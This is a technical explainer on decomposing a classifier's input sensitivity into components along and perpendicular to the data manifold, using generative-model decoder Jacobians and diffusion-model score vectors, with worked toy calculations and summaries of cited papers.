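# Using generative models to separate on-manifold from off-manifold input sensitivity

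## What it means to split a network's input sensitivity

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Researchers measure it to study how well networks generalise to new data, how easily small disturbances cause errors, and which parts of an input drove a prediction. The usual measures treat every direction of change alike. But the inputs a network meets in practice, such as photographs, scans or handwritten digits, are a tiny subset of all possible inputs. Some changes turn one realistic image into another, while others produce an unrealistic image. Splitting the sensitivity means measuring the network's response to these two kinds of change separately. This requires knowing which directions produce each kind of change at each input. One way to find out is to use a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples resembling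 its training data.

### The input Jacobian

A network f takes d numbers as input and returns C numbers, where d is called the ambient dimension. For a classifier of 32 × 32 greyscale images, d = 1024, one coordinate per pixel, and C is the number of classes. The input Jacobian J at an input x is the C × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j. Each row is the gradient of one output, so J is a single gradient when C = 1. If the input changes by a small vector v, the output changes by approximately Jv.

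Most work summarises J with a single number, its Frobenius norm ‖J‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that ‖J‖² measures the average response to noise that favours no direction. If we add independent Gaussian noise with small variance ε to each coordinate of x, the products of noise in different coordinates average to zero in the expected squared change of the output. Each entry of J contributes ε times its square, so the total is ε‖J‖².

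The Jacobian depends on which outputs one differentiates. Novak and colleagues use the class probabilities and report that the Jacobian of the raw class scores, which the softmax converts to probabilities, was less predictive of test performance. Others prefer the raw scores. The split works for either, but the resulting numbers are not comparable.

### Tangent and normal directions

An image of a handwritten 7 can be treated as a single point in a space with 1024 axes, one per pixel. Slanting the 7 slightly, thickening its stroke or widening it gives another plausible 7 at a nearby point, and combining such adjustments moves the point around on a curved surface. Changing every pixel by a small random amount instead adds grey static that is not part of normal handwriting, and moves the point off the surface. This surface is the data manifold, the low-dimensional curved set in input space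 on or near which real data are assumed to lie. Its intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which a data point can vary while staying on it.

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists, among the general priors useful for machine learning, the assumption that probability mass concentrates near regions of much smaller dimension than the space that contains the data. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments for it. Pixel values drawn uniformly at random would practically never form a natural image, whereas almost any natural image still looks natural after a slight deformation. Statistical estimates of intrinsic dimension on common image datasets are orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. The survey also lists ways in which the assumption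 may fail to hold exactly. The dimension may vary between regions, the surface may have singular points where it is not smooth, and the data may only cluster near a surface. An exact manifold is therefore a useful idealisation.

At a point x on the manifold, the tangent space is the k-dimensional flat space of directions along the surface, such as slanting the 7. The normal space consists of the directions perpendicular to the tangent space, and its dimension, d − k, is called the codimension. Any small change v can be written in exactly one way as a tangent part plus a normal part. This decomposition is standard differential geometry, and researchers also use it outside machine learning. *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026), a neuroscience paper, starts from it and then divides the normal part into a change of overall gain and a remainder.

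Two matrices, called projectors, compute the decomposition. Let the columns of U be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space. Then P_T = UUᵀ keeps the tangent part of any vector, and P_N = I − P_T, with I the identity matrix, keeps the normal part. Both matrices are symmetric, applying either one twice has the same effect as applying it once, and P_T P_N = 0.

The squared norm of J now separates cleanly. Write it as a trace, ‖J‖² = tr(J Jᵀ), and insert I = P_T + P_N in the middle:

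‖J‖² = tr(J P_T Jᵀ) + tr(J P_N Jᵀ).

Since P_T = P_T P_Tᵀ, the first term equals tr((J P_T)(J P_T)ᵀ), which is ‖J P_T‖². The same step works for P_N, so

‖J‖² = ‖J P_T‖² + ‖J P_N‖².

This is Pythagoras' theorem applied to each row of J and added up over the rows. There is no cross term, so every bit of squared sensitivity belongs to one side or the other. (The identity holds for the squares only. The unsquared norms do not add up.)

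### The tangential fraction and its chance level

For a gradient g, the tangential fraction ‖P_T g‖ / ‖g‖ is the length of the tangent part of g divided by the length of g. It is 1 for a gradient that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one perpendicular to it. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) use this fraction to judge whether the gradient of a classifier's predicted class highlights structure found in real images.

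A random vector still has a fraction above zero. Suppose its d coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the axes doesn't change this distribution, so we can align the first k axes with the tangent space. The squared length of the tangent part is then a sum of k squared coordinates, each with mean 1, and the squared length of the whole vector is a sum of d of them. The squared fraction is therefore about k/d, and the fraction about √(k/d). Bordt and colleagues give the example of a digit dataset with k = 10 and d = 1024, where √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1. On that dataset, the average fraction for gradients would have to be clearly above 0.1 to show that they are related to the manifold.

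The chance level varies considerably between settings. Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits to 256 × 256 pixels, which largely preserves the shape of the manifold but raises d to 65,536. The chance level fell to 0.012, and the measured fractions fell too. As k approaches d, the chance level approaches 1 and the fraction becomes uninformative, because every vector is then almost entirely tangent. They cite this as a reason to avoid generative models with very large latent spaces, even though those produce better images.

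Sensitivity per direction removes the effect of the unequal head count. Divide each squared part by the number of directions it covers:

tangent: ‖J P_T‖² / k  normal: ‖J P_N‖² / (d − k)

A network equally sensitive in all directions has equal tangent and normal values per direction, and its tangential fraction is at the chance level. The share of total squared sensitivity and the value per direction can give very different impressions. Bordt and colleagues found a mean tangential fraction of 0.31 for a normally trained classifier on the 1024-pixel digits. For a gradient with exactly that fraction, 0.31² ≈ 0.10, so about 90 per cent of the squared sensitivity is normal. But 1014 normal directions share that 90 per cent, while only 10 tangent directions share the rest, so the tangent value per direction is about 11 times the normal one. The share of the total matters for random pixel noise,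 nearly all of which falls in the normal directions. The value per direction is the better guide to how the network responds to the variation in real images.

### Why one total is not enough

Two functions can have the same total gradient norm but behave differently on the data. Suppose the input space is a plane and the data manifold is its horizontal axis, so that d = 2 and k = 1. The functions f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ and h(x₁, x₂) = 3x₂ both have a gradient of length 3 everywhere. On the data, f increases steadily with x₁, while h is always zero. Anyone who evaluated h only on real inputs would think it was constant, even though it changes as soon as an input moves off the axis.

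Trained networks are open to the same problem. If the training data lie exactly on a manifold, adding a function that is zero on the manifold changes none of the network's training predictions, however steep the function is just beside it. The labels constrain the tangent part of J, while the normal part depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and any added noise or penalty. Bordt and colleagues prove that there are classification problems on which a maximum-margin classifier makes no test errors, although its gradient is tangent to the manifold on nearly half of the inputs and perpendicular to it on nearly half. They constructed the problem for this purpose, so the theorem does not establish how often this occurs with real images, but it does show that the split cannot be inferred from accuracy.

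Splitting a network's sensitivity at one point into directions along and out of the manifold is easy to confuse with comparing its total sensitivity at points near the data and far from them. Novak and colleagues made the second comparison. They took a network that classified its training digits perfectly and measured its Jacobian norm along closed elliptical paths through input space. On a path through three training digits of different classes, the norm dropped sharply near each digit, while on random paths far from any data it stayed roughly uniform. But a small total norm at a training digit doesn't show whether the remaining sensitivity runs along the manifold or out of it.

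Bengio and colleagues suppose that different classes occupy separate manifolds and that small movements along one of them tend to preserve the class, which suggests that a good classifier should respond little to tangent changes. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that the best possible classifier is more robust off the manifold than on it, and that its gradients therefore lie approximately along the manifold. These views are compatible, because a classifier's tangent sensitivity can be small in absolute terms and still be large relative to its normal sensitivity. A tangential fraction captures only the relative size, so a fraction reported without the two norms doesn't show whether the network's overall sensitivity is low or high.

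### Three generative models

The tangent space has a known formula for a toy manifold but not for photographs, where three kinds of generative model can be used instead.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator G takes a latent code z, a list of random numbers usually drawn from a standard Gaussian and usually much shorter than d, and returns a data point G(z). The second network learns to tell real examples from generated ones, while G learns to produce examples that the second network misclassifies. After training, only G matters here. As z varies, G(z) traces out a surface with at most as many dimensions as z has entries. Training can go wrong because, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe, the original training objective provides no gradient to bring the generated surface and the real one together while they do not overlap. A basic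 GAN also has no component that maps a real image back to its code.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has such a component. Its encoder maps a data point to a small Gaussian cloud of latent codes, and its decoder, also written G, maps a code back to a data point. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises clouds that stray from a standard Gaussian. The model adds noise to the decoder's output, so its probability density covers all of input space, and the surface in question is the one that G(z) traces before the noise is added. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report a theoretical result that, under idealised conditions, a VAE with more than k latent dimensions uses only k of them. In practice, researchers often equate k with the length of the code, which makes it a design choice. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), which takes its tangent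 spaces from the VAE inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, treats the decoder as defining a manifold whose intrinsic dimension is that of the latent space.

A diffusion model works without a short code. Training corrupts real data with Gaussian noise at many levels σ, and the network learns the score at each level. The score is the gradient of the log-density of the corrupted data, so at every point of input space it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The network learns it by denoising. If a noisy point x came from a clean point x₀, the training target is (x₀ − x)/σ², and since many clean points could have produced the same x, the network learns the average of these targets. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and follows the learned score, adding some fresh noise, while lowering σ step by step. Close to the manifold and at low noise, the density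 changes far more steeply across the surface than along it. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that as the noise goes to zero, the direction of the true score at a point near the manifold approaches the direction to the nearest point on it, and the score's tangent part vanishes relative to its normal part.

A GAN or a VAE provides a map onto a surface, and the derivatives of that map give tangent directions. A diffusion model provides vectors that point back toward a surface, and a collection of those vectors gives normal directions. Either set of directions is enough in principle, since P_T and P_N add up to the identity.

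Every such split is relative to the learned manifold, the surface that the generative model has learned, which may differ from the data manifold in position, tilt or dimension. Where the two differ, the split counts some of the network's normal sensitivity as tangent sensitivity, or the reverse. This report calls that error leakage. The identity ‖J‖² = ‖J P_T‖² + ‖J P_N‖² can't be used to detect leakage, because it holds for any pair of complementary projectors, including incorrect ones.

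## Tangent directions from the Jacobian of a GAN or VAE decoder

Changing the latent code z of a GAN or VAE by a small vector v moves the data point G(z) along the learned manifold by approximately J_G v, where J_G is the Jacobian of the decoder G at z. For d-dimensional data and a k-dimensional latent code, J_G is a d × k matrix whose j-th column is the rate of change of G(z) with respect to the j-th latent coordinate. The product J_G v is a weighted sum of these columns, so the columns span the tangent space of the learned manifold at G(z) as long as they are linearly independent.

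A surface in three dimensions is small enough to follow by hand. Let

G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁²),

which bends a flat sheet into a trough, with d = 3 and k = 2. The code (1, 0) gives the point (1, 0, 1). Differentiating G with respect to z₁ gives (1, 0, 2z₁), which is (1, 0, 2) at this code, and differentiating with respect to z₂ gives (0, 1, 0). These are the two tangent vectors. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so that its gradient is g = (3, 1, 1) everywhere. To find the tangential part of g at some input, one finds the input's latent code, computes J_G there, turns the columns into perpendicular unit vectors and projects g onto them.

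### Finding the latent code

The latent code is already known if one draws z from the latent distribution and uses x = G(z) as the test input. Then x lies exactly on the learned manifold, and J_G gives the exact tangent space there. However, x is not a real data point and has no label. Bordt and colleagues trained an extra classifier on latent codes and reconstructed images, then used it to label the samples from their VAE.

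For a real input x, an encoder h supplies a code in one forward pass. A VAE already has an encoder, and Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, use the mean of the Gaussian it returns as the code. But the reconstruction G(h(x)) is usually not x, and a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small error in the derivatives. *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases* (2026), which covers a manifold with several overlapping encoder–decoder pairs, allows for reconstructions that are close to the input but generally off the true manifold, and it imposes a separate condition on the derivatives.

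Because x and its reconstruction G(h(x)) differ, taking the classifier's gradient at x and the tangent space at G(h(x)) also mixes two different points in the split. For datasets where their VAE samples were not realistic enough, Bordt and colleagues replaced every real image with its reconstruction, kept the original label, and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. This puts the gradient and the tangent space at the same point, but the classifier under study is then one of slightly altered images.

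For a GAN, someone has to train the encoder. Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, tried three ways of doing this:

- Train the generator first, freeze it, and then train the encoder to recover z from G(z). The reconstruction of a real image was often a different kind of object. One likely reason is that the encoder never sees a real image in training. Adding a loss on real images made no significant difference in their early trials.
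- Train the encoder and generator together, a method known as BiGAN. The second network of the GAN, the discriminator, now judges pairs of a code and an image. It has to tell a real image with its encoded code, (h(x), x), from a sampled code with its generated image, (z, G(z)). Reconstructions improved, but a considerable fraction still changed class.
- Add the pair (h(x), G(h(x))) as a further fake example. This stops the discriminator from accepting reconstructions that don't match their code. A separately trained classifier made fewer errors on these reconstructions than on the BiGAN ones.

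The last two methods require training the GAN from scratch, which rules out using a generator that somebody else has already trained.

Inversion by optimisation needs only the generator. It starts from some code z and reduces ‖G(z) − x‖² by gradient descent. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through G, and the search usually needs many steps. It often has to be run from several starting codes because it can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Where it converges, the gradient of the squared error, −2J_Gᵀ(x − G(z)), is zero, so the remaining error x − G(z) is perpendicular to every column of J_G. The error then lies entirely in the normal space, which an encoder does not guarantee.

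The input (1.2, 0, 0.9) lies slightly off the trough's surface. Optimisation finds the code (1, 0), whose point (1, 0, 1) is 0.22 away from the input, and the error (0.2, 0, −0.1) is perpendicular to both tangent vectors at that point. An encoder that copies the first two coordinates inverts G perfectly for every point on the surface, but for this input it returns (1.2, 0), whose point (1.2, 0, 1.44) is 0.54 away. The first tangent vector there is (1, 0, 2.4), and the squared tangential length of g is 5.3, compared with 6 at the nearest point.

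### Computing the Jacobian

Automatic differentiation can run through a network in two directions. Forward mode takes a latent direction v and returns J_G v, so each pass gives one column. Reverse mode, the kind used for training, takes one output coordinate and returns its derivatives with respect to all inputs, so each pass gives one row. A decoder has few inputs and many outputs, which makes forward mode far cheaper. Finite differences work with any decoder, even one that offers no derivatives: move one latent coordinate by a small step δ, decode, subtract G(z) and divide by δ. The table gives the number of passes per input, using the dimensions of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Bordt and colleagues as an example. (CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

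| Method | Passes per input | d = 3072, k = 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward mode through G | k | 144 |
| One-sided finite differences through G | k + 1 | 145 |
| Reverse mode through G | d | 3072 |
| Reverse mode through an encoder | k | 144 |

The step δ must be small enough that the surface is nearly flat over it. On the trough, δ = 0.1 gives (1, 0, 2.1) for the first tangent vector, which lowers the squared tangential length of g from 6 to 5.8. Stepping both ways and subtracting, [G(z + δe₁) − G(z − δe₁)]/(2δ), where e₁ is the unit vector along z₁, gives exactly (1, 0, 2) on this surface but takes almost twice as many decoder passes. If δ is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference. Images need smaller steps than the trough. Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that even shifting an image is a highly non-linear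 change in pixel space, and that a straight-line approximation holds only for very small shifts.

Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, smooth over some of this by encoding an image, decoding several points along each latent axis, and running a principal component analysis on the points for each axis. The first component, the direction in which those points vary most, serves as the tangent vector for that axis. With five points per axis and k = 144, this takes 720 decoder passes per image. Principal components conventionally have length one, so they don't show how far the decoder moves the image along each axis. If the decoder barely uses an axis, that axis's component is mostly noise but has the same length as the others.

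The network's activations and normalisation affect the Jacobian. With ReLU activations, G is piecewise linear, and its tangent space changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off. Batch normalisation makes each output depend on the other images in the batch during training. Kumar and colleagues instead used smoother ELU activations and weight normalisation, so that every Jacobian varied smoothly and depended on one image alone. With a generator that is already trained, one can switch batch normalisation to its fixed evaluation statistics, but the abrupt changes from ReLU remain.

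### From columns to a projection

The columns of J_G are generally neither perpendicular nor of length one, so one can't use them directly in the projector P_T = UUᵀ. A QR decomposition converts them, one after another, into perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. A singular value decomposition (SVD), J_G = USVᵀ, also gives such a basis, as Shao and colleagues note, and it ranks the directions by singular value. Each singular value is the distance the data point moves per unit step along the matching latent direction. Both decompositions take on the order of dk² operations, about 64 million for the CIFAR-10 dimensions in the table, which is small compared with the computation in the 144 decoder passes.

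On the trough the two columns are already perpendicular. The first has length √5 and the second has length 1, so the basis is (1, 0, 2)/√5 and (0, 1, 0). The dot products of g = (3, 1, 1) with these vectors are 5/√5 = √5 and 1. This gives

P_T g = (1, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 2),

P_N g = g − P_T g = (2, 0, −1).

The tangential and normal parts of g have squared lengths 6 and 5, which add up to 11, the squared length of g. The tangential fraction is √(6/11) ≈ 0.74. This is below the chance level, which is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 because two of the three directions are tangent. (In dimensions this small, the average fraction for a random vector is slightly lower than √(k/d), at π/4 ≈ 0.79, but 0.74 is below that too.) The squared length per direction is 6/2 = 3 for the tangent directions and 5 for the normal one, so per direction the network responds more strongly to leaving the surface than to moving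 along it.

One has to drop weak directions before projecting. Suppose the trough's generator had a third latent coordinate that it hardly used, with the Jacobian column (0.00002, 0, −0.00001). QR would stretch this column to length one, so the three unit vectors would span the whole space and every gradient would have a tangential fraction of 1. An SVD shows the problem, because the third singular value is about 0.00002 and the other two are 2.24 and 1. Real networks rarely show such a clean gap. Bengio and colleagues expect smooth models to have large and relatively small singular values where an exact manifold model would have non-zero values and exact zeros, so one has to choose a threshold.

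Shao and colleagues show that J_G has rank k at every code, so no direction vanishes, if the activation function is smooth and monotonic and every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. One can check the weight matrices once after training, whereas checking the Jacobian at every possible code is infeasible. But full rank only means that no singular value is exactly zero, so one could still be as small as 0.00002. The surface may also cross itself, in which case a single data point has two codes and two tangent spaces.

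A full tangent projector for one CIFAR-10 image is a 3072 × 3072 matrix, and storing the projectors for all 50,000 training images would take about 1.9 terabytes in single precision. Yi and colleagues instead write each projector as A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, where the columns of A are the tangent vectors, and store the two d × k matrices A and A(AᵀA)⁻¹. An orthonormal basis U needs only one d × k matrix per image, because P_T g = U(Uᵀg), and with k = 144 the bases for the whole dataset take 88 gigabytes. Yi and colleagues compute the tangents once before they train a classifier, and training then takes 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training. They omit random crops and flips because each stored tangent space belongs to the unaltered image.

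### Stretching of the latent space

The derivative of f(G(z)) with respect to z resembles on-manifold sensitivity and is easier to compute, but the two differ. By the chain rule, the derivative is J_f J_G, where J_f is the classifier's input Jacobian. For a single output, it takes one backward pass through the classifier and generator. On the trough, f(G(z)) = 3z₁ + z₂ + z₁², whose gradient at (1, 0) is (5, 1). This gradient can't be the tangential part of g, because its squared length is 26 and that of g is only 11.

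The number is larger because it also counts how far G stretches latent space. A unit step in z₁ moves the data point by √5 ≈ 2.24 units, so the derivative with respect to z₁ is √5 times the sensitivity per unit of distance in input space. Dividing the squared derivative by the squared stretch gives 25/5 = 5 for the first direction and 1/1 = 1 for the second, which adds up to 6 again. In general the stretches interact, and the correction uses the k × k matrix J_GᵀJ_G:

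‖P_T g‖² = (J_Gᵀg)ᵀ (J_GᵀJ_G)⁻¹ (J_Gᵀg).

At (1, 0), J_GᵀJ_G is the diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1.

The squared latent gradient, taken through the generator, and the squared tangential sensitivity can change in opposite directions. At the code (0, 0) the trough is level and G does not stretch distances, so the latent gradient is (3, 1) and both squared quantities equal 10. Moving to (1, 0) raises the squared latent gradient to 26 but lowers the squared tangential sensitivity to 6, so comparing latent gradients would rank the two inputs' tangential sensitivities in the wrong order. The latent gradient also depends on the arbitrary units of the code. If we write z₁ = 10w and use w as the latent coordinate, the surface is the same and the projection still gives 6 at the same point, but the squared latent gradient becomes 50² + 1² = 2501.

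The latent gradient is still useful. Latent codes usually follow a standard Gaussian, so the data tend to vary a lot in directions that G stretches a lot, and J_f J_G measures the response to that typical variation. But the latent space has no coordinates for the normal directions, so pairing the latent gradient with a normal component doesn't split the sensitivity into on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

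*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) describes the latent space as a distorted view of the input space and uses J_GᵀJ_G to measure distances in it. For two codes that differ by a small Δz, the squared distance between their data points is Δzᵀ J_GᵀJ_G Δz. The paper tests whether the distortion matters by using k-means to cluster the latent codes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On three sets of three digits, clustering by ordinary latent distance gave F-measures, which combine precision and recall, of 78, 78 and 65 per cent. Clustering by distances that account for the distortion gave 94, 90 and 81 per cent. The corrected distance also includes a term for the decoder's output noise, so stretching may not account for all of the gain.

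Shao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on CelebA (celebrity faces) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and compared straight lines in latent space with the shortest paths along the generated surface. The shortest paths were only a little shorter than the straight lines, but about 35 per cent shorter on a saddle-shaped toy surface. They conclude that the surfaces learned from real images have almost no curvature.

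The projection is still needed despite that result, for two reasons. First, if a generator stretches one latent direction five times as much as another, by the same factors everywhere, shortest paths are straight in latent space, but the latent gradients are still wrong as a measure of sensitivity. Second, curvature in this sense concerns only distances within the surface. Shao and colleagues give the example of a sheet of paper rolled into a spiral, which has zero curvature although it bends through space. Its tangent plane turns from point to point, so J_G has to be recomputed at each input even when the generator's surface is flat. The same is true of the trough, which can be made by bending a flat sheet without stretching it.

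### Generator columns or encoder rows

Researchers first took tangent directions from an encoder. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011) used a contractive autoencoder, which adds a penalty on the squared norm of the encoder's Jacobian J_h to the reconstruction error. The penalty makes the encoder less sensitive to every input direction, but to reconstruct accurately it must stay sensitive to the directions that distinguish neighbouring training examples. They took the SVD of J_h at each training point and kept the leading singular vectors as tangents. On MNIST these looked like small translations and rotations. With a penalty on its sensitivity along 15 of these tangents, a pretrained classifier had an error rate of 0.81 per cent, compared with 1.04 per cent without the penalty. They chose 15 for its effect on classification, so it is not an estimate of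 the digit manifold's dimension.

Kumar and colleagues had a GAN and a trained encoder, so they could take tangent directions from either the k columns of J_G or the k rows of J_h. They chose the encoder rows because these took less computation. In 2017 most deep learning packages offered only reverse mode, which takes k passes to compute the rows of J_h but d passes to compute the columns of J_G. Common packages such as PyTorch and JAX now also support forward mode, so this reason largely no longer applies.

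Using the rows of the encoder's Jacobian J_h instead of the columns of J_G can change the result. Kumar and colleagues argue that the two sets span the same space, because h(G(z)) = z implies J_h J_G = I, but this identity doesn't guarantee it. On the trough, the encoder that copies the first two coordinates, h(x) = (x₁, x₂), satisfies the identity, and the rows of its Jacobian are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These span the horizontal plane, which is not the tangent space at (1, 0, 1). Projecting g onto them gives (3, 1, 0), with a squared length of 10 and a tangential fraction of 0.95. This is well above the chance level of 0.82, while the true fraction of 0.74 is below it.

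The rows of J_h span the tangent space only if the encoder also has zero derivative in every normal direction. The contractive penalty on ‖J_h‖² favours such encoders. Every J_h that satisfies J_h J_G = I is the sum of (J_GᵀJ_G)⁻¹J_Gᵀ, whose rows are tangent, and a matrix whose rows are normal. The squared norms of these two parts add, so J_h is smallest when the normal part is zero. On the trough, this smallest J_h has rows (0.2, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0) and a squared norm of 1.2, while the encoder that copies coordinates has a squared norm of 2. The adversarial training of a BiGAN has no such penalty, and Kumar and colleagues report that the tangents from their generator looked different from those of their encoder, and more colourful, although both traced the outlines of the objects.

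*MaDeL* (2026), a paper on training losses for generative models, analyses an autoencoder that learns to predict the clean input. It derives that, to leading order in the size of the disturbance, the rows of the encoder's Jacobian lie in the tangent space, so changes normal to the manifold do not affect the code. When the training target is instead what the paper calls δ-prediction, the encoder's Jacobian lies in the normal space. The paper checks both results on a spiral in the plane. If they carry over to images, which are far more complex, the Jacobian rows of a clean-input encoder would be a valid source of tangents that takes little compute. For a measurement that will be interpreted on its own, the columns of J_G are the safer choice because they are tangent to the learned manifold by construction.

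Kumar and colleagues also wanted only the dominant tangent directions, because the learned manifold only approximates the data manifold and the encoder only roughly inverts the generator. Computing the SVD of J_h at every training image would give these directions, but it would take a lot of computation during training. They instead inserted a bottleneck into the finished model. One small network compresses the code to 10 numbers and another expands it back. They trained the pair, with everything else frozen, so that the image generated from the expanded code stayed close to the original reconstruction. Differentiating the 10 numbers with respect to the input gives 10 tangent directions in 10 reverse passes. These directions are not perpendicular, so a projection still needs a QR step. Training a GAN with a 10-number code from the start would have been simpler, but it approximated the data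 badly.

The bottleneck directions only partly match the SVD directions. Kumar and colleagues compared the two 10-dimensional subspaces by their principal angles, which pair the closest directions first, then the next closest. An angle of 0° means that both subspaces contain the direction, and 90° means that the paired directions are orthogonal. Averaged over ten test images, the angles on SVHN rise from 1° for the first pair to 22° for the fifth and 82° for the tenth. On CIFAR-10 they rise from 2° to 34° to 85°. A vector from one subspace therefore keeps, on average, about 66% of its squared length on SVHN and 56% on CIFAR-10 when projected onto the other (the mean squared cosine of the angles). The closest few directions are fairly stable, and the rest depend on the method. This is tolerable for a training penalty, but a tangential fraction computed with one set of 10 directions needn't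 agree with a fraction computed with the other.

Kumar and colleagues' classification results are indirect evidence that the tangents contain real information. With 500 labelled images from SVHN, penalizing the classifier's sensitivity along the 10 tangents cut the test error from 18.4 to 5.9 per cent, while penalizing its sensitivity in all directions cut it to 10.3 per cent. With 1000 labels the penalty on all directions did slightly better, 4.7 against 5.3 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 the two were about equal. They attribute the weak gains on CIFAR-10 to an encoder that inverted the generator poorly there. They also mention a limit that better tangents wouldn't remove. A mirror flip can never appear as a tangent direction, because their model has no smooth path from a photograph to its mirror image, even though the two are equally realistic.

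### GAN or VAE as the source

A VAE is more convenient than a GAN because it comes with an encoder. But latent dimensions left unused in training produce columns of J_G that contain little but noise. An SVD can identify these columns, but it can't reveal directions of real variation that the generator never learned, because those directions have no columns in J_G.

A GAN needs an encoder or a separate search to find the latent code of each real image, and both can return a code whose image belongs to another class. A quick check is to run the classifier on G(z) and discard inputs whose predicted class changes. Kumar and colleagues argue that GANs are worth the extra trouble because they generate more realistic images than VAEs and so presumably learn a more accurate surface. They did not measure the surface's accuracy, which they left outside the scope of their paper. Realistic samples show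 that the generated points lie close to the data, but they are weak evidence that the surface has the right slope or covers all the directions in which the data vary.

Many VAE decoders output a mean μ(z), which traces the surface, and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel. Arvanitidis and colleagues show that the expected distance matrix for such a decoder is J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ, where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the two outputs. The second term is useful for their purpose because it lengthens paths through regions where the decoder is uncertain. In the projection formula it causes an error, so only the mean should be differentiated when splitting a gradient. If the second term added 5 to the first diagonal entry on the trough, the squared tangential length of g would come out as 25/10 + 1 = 3.5 instead of 6, and the missing 2.5 would be counted in the normal part.

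## Normal directions from a diffusion model's score

At low noise, a diffusion model's score points from a noisy input toward the nearest point on the manifold, so it is perpendicular to the manifold there. The score vectors at enough noisy points around one input span the normal space.

### Why the score points at the manifold

When Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ corrupts the data, the density of noisy points at x is an integral over all the clean points y that could have produced x:

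p_σ(x) = ∫ N(x; y, σ²I) p(y) dy.

Here p(y) is the density of clean data on the manifold and N(x; y, σ²I) is the density at x of a Gaussian centred on y. Differentiating this Gaussian with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/σ². Dividing the whole expression by p_σ(x) then turns the gradient of the density into the gradient of the log-density, and turns the integral into an average over clean points, weighted by how probable each one is given x. The result is

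∇ log p_σ(x) = (E[x₀ | x] − x) / σ²,

which is the expected clean point minus the noisy point, divided by σ². A denoiser trained to minimise squared error learns to output E[x₀ | x], so one subtraction and one division turn a denoiser into a score. Many diffusion models predict the added noise instead, scaled to have standard deviation 1, and their score is minus that prediction divided by σ.

When σ is small, only clean points close to x have much weight. They lie on a small, nearly flat patch of the manifold around the point nearest to x, so their average is close to that point and the score points toward it.

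Let M be the surface on which the data lie, and let n be the unit vector from a noisy point x towards its nearest point π(x) on M. Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds*, the published version of their 2022 paper, that the cosine of the angle between n and the true score at x goes to 1 as the noise level goes to 0. They assume that M is compact and smooth, that the density of the data on M is smooth and stays above some positive minimum, and that x is close enough to M for π(x) to be unique.

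The proof splits M into a small patch E around π(x) and everything else. For points y in E, the vector y − x has a component along n of at least ‖π(x) − x‖ − ε, and a component of at most ε in any direction perpendicular to n, where ε is the radius of a ball that contains the patch. Points outside E are farther from x than points inside it, and their total Gaussian weight, relative to the weight of E, shrinks exponentially as σ falls. In the limit, the ratio of the score's component in any perpendicular direction to its component along n is at most

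(p_max / p_min) · ε / (‖π(x) − x‖ − ε),

where p_max and p_min are the largest and smallest values of the data density on M. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the ratio goes to 0. The bound also shows why the density must stay above a positive minimum: if p_min were 0, the bound would be infinite.

The score can still have a tangential part at any noise level above zero. If the data are denser on one side of π(x) than on the other, the average clean point shifts towards the denser side. As σ falls, the tangential part stays bounded while the normal part grows, so the normal part eventually dominates.

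### From score vectors to a normal space

Stanczuk and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm for estimating the intrinsic dimension at one data point, and the same calculation gives the normal space:

1. Choose an input x₀ and a low noise level σ. The lowest level in their own models was 0.01 for synthetic images and 0.009 for MNIST.
2. Make K = 4d noisy copies of x₀, each with fresh Gaussian noise.
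3. Evaluate the score network once at each copy.
4. Stack the K score vectors as the columns of a d × K matrix S.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition of S. Its left singular vectors are d perpendicular unit vectors in input space, and each singular value measures how strongly the collected scores point along the matching vector.
6. Take the vectors with large singular values as normal directions and the rest as tangent directions. They place the cut at the largest drop between consecutive singular values.

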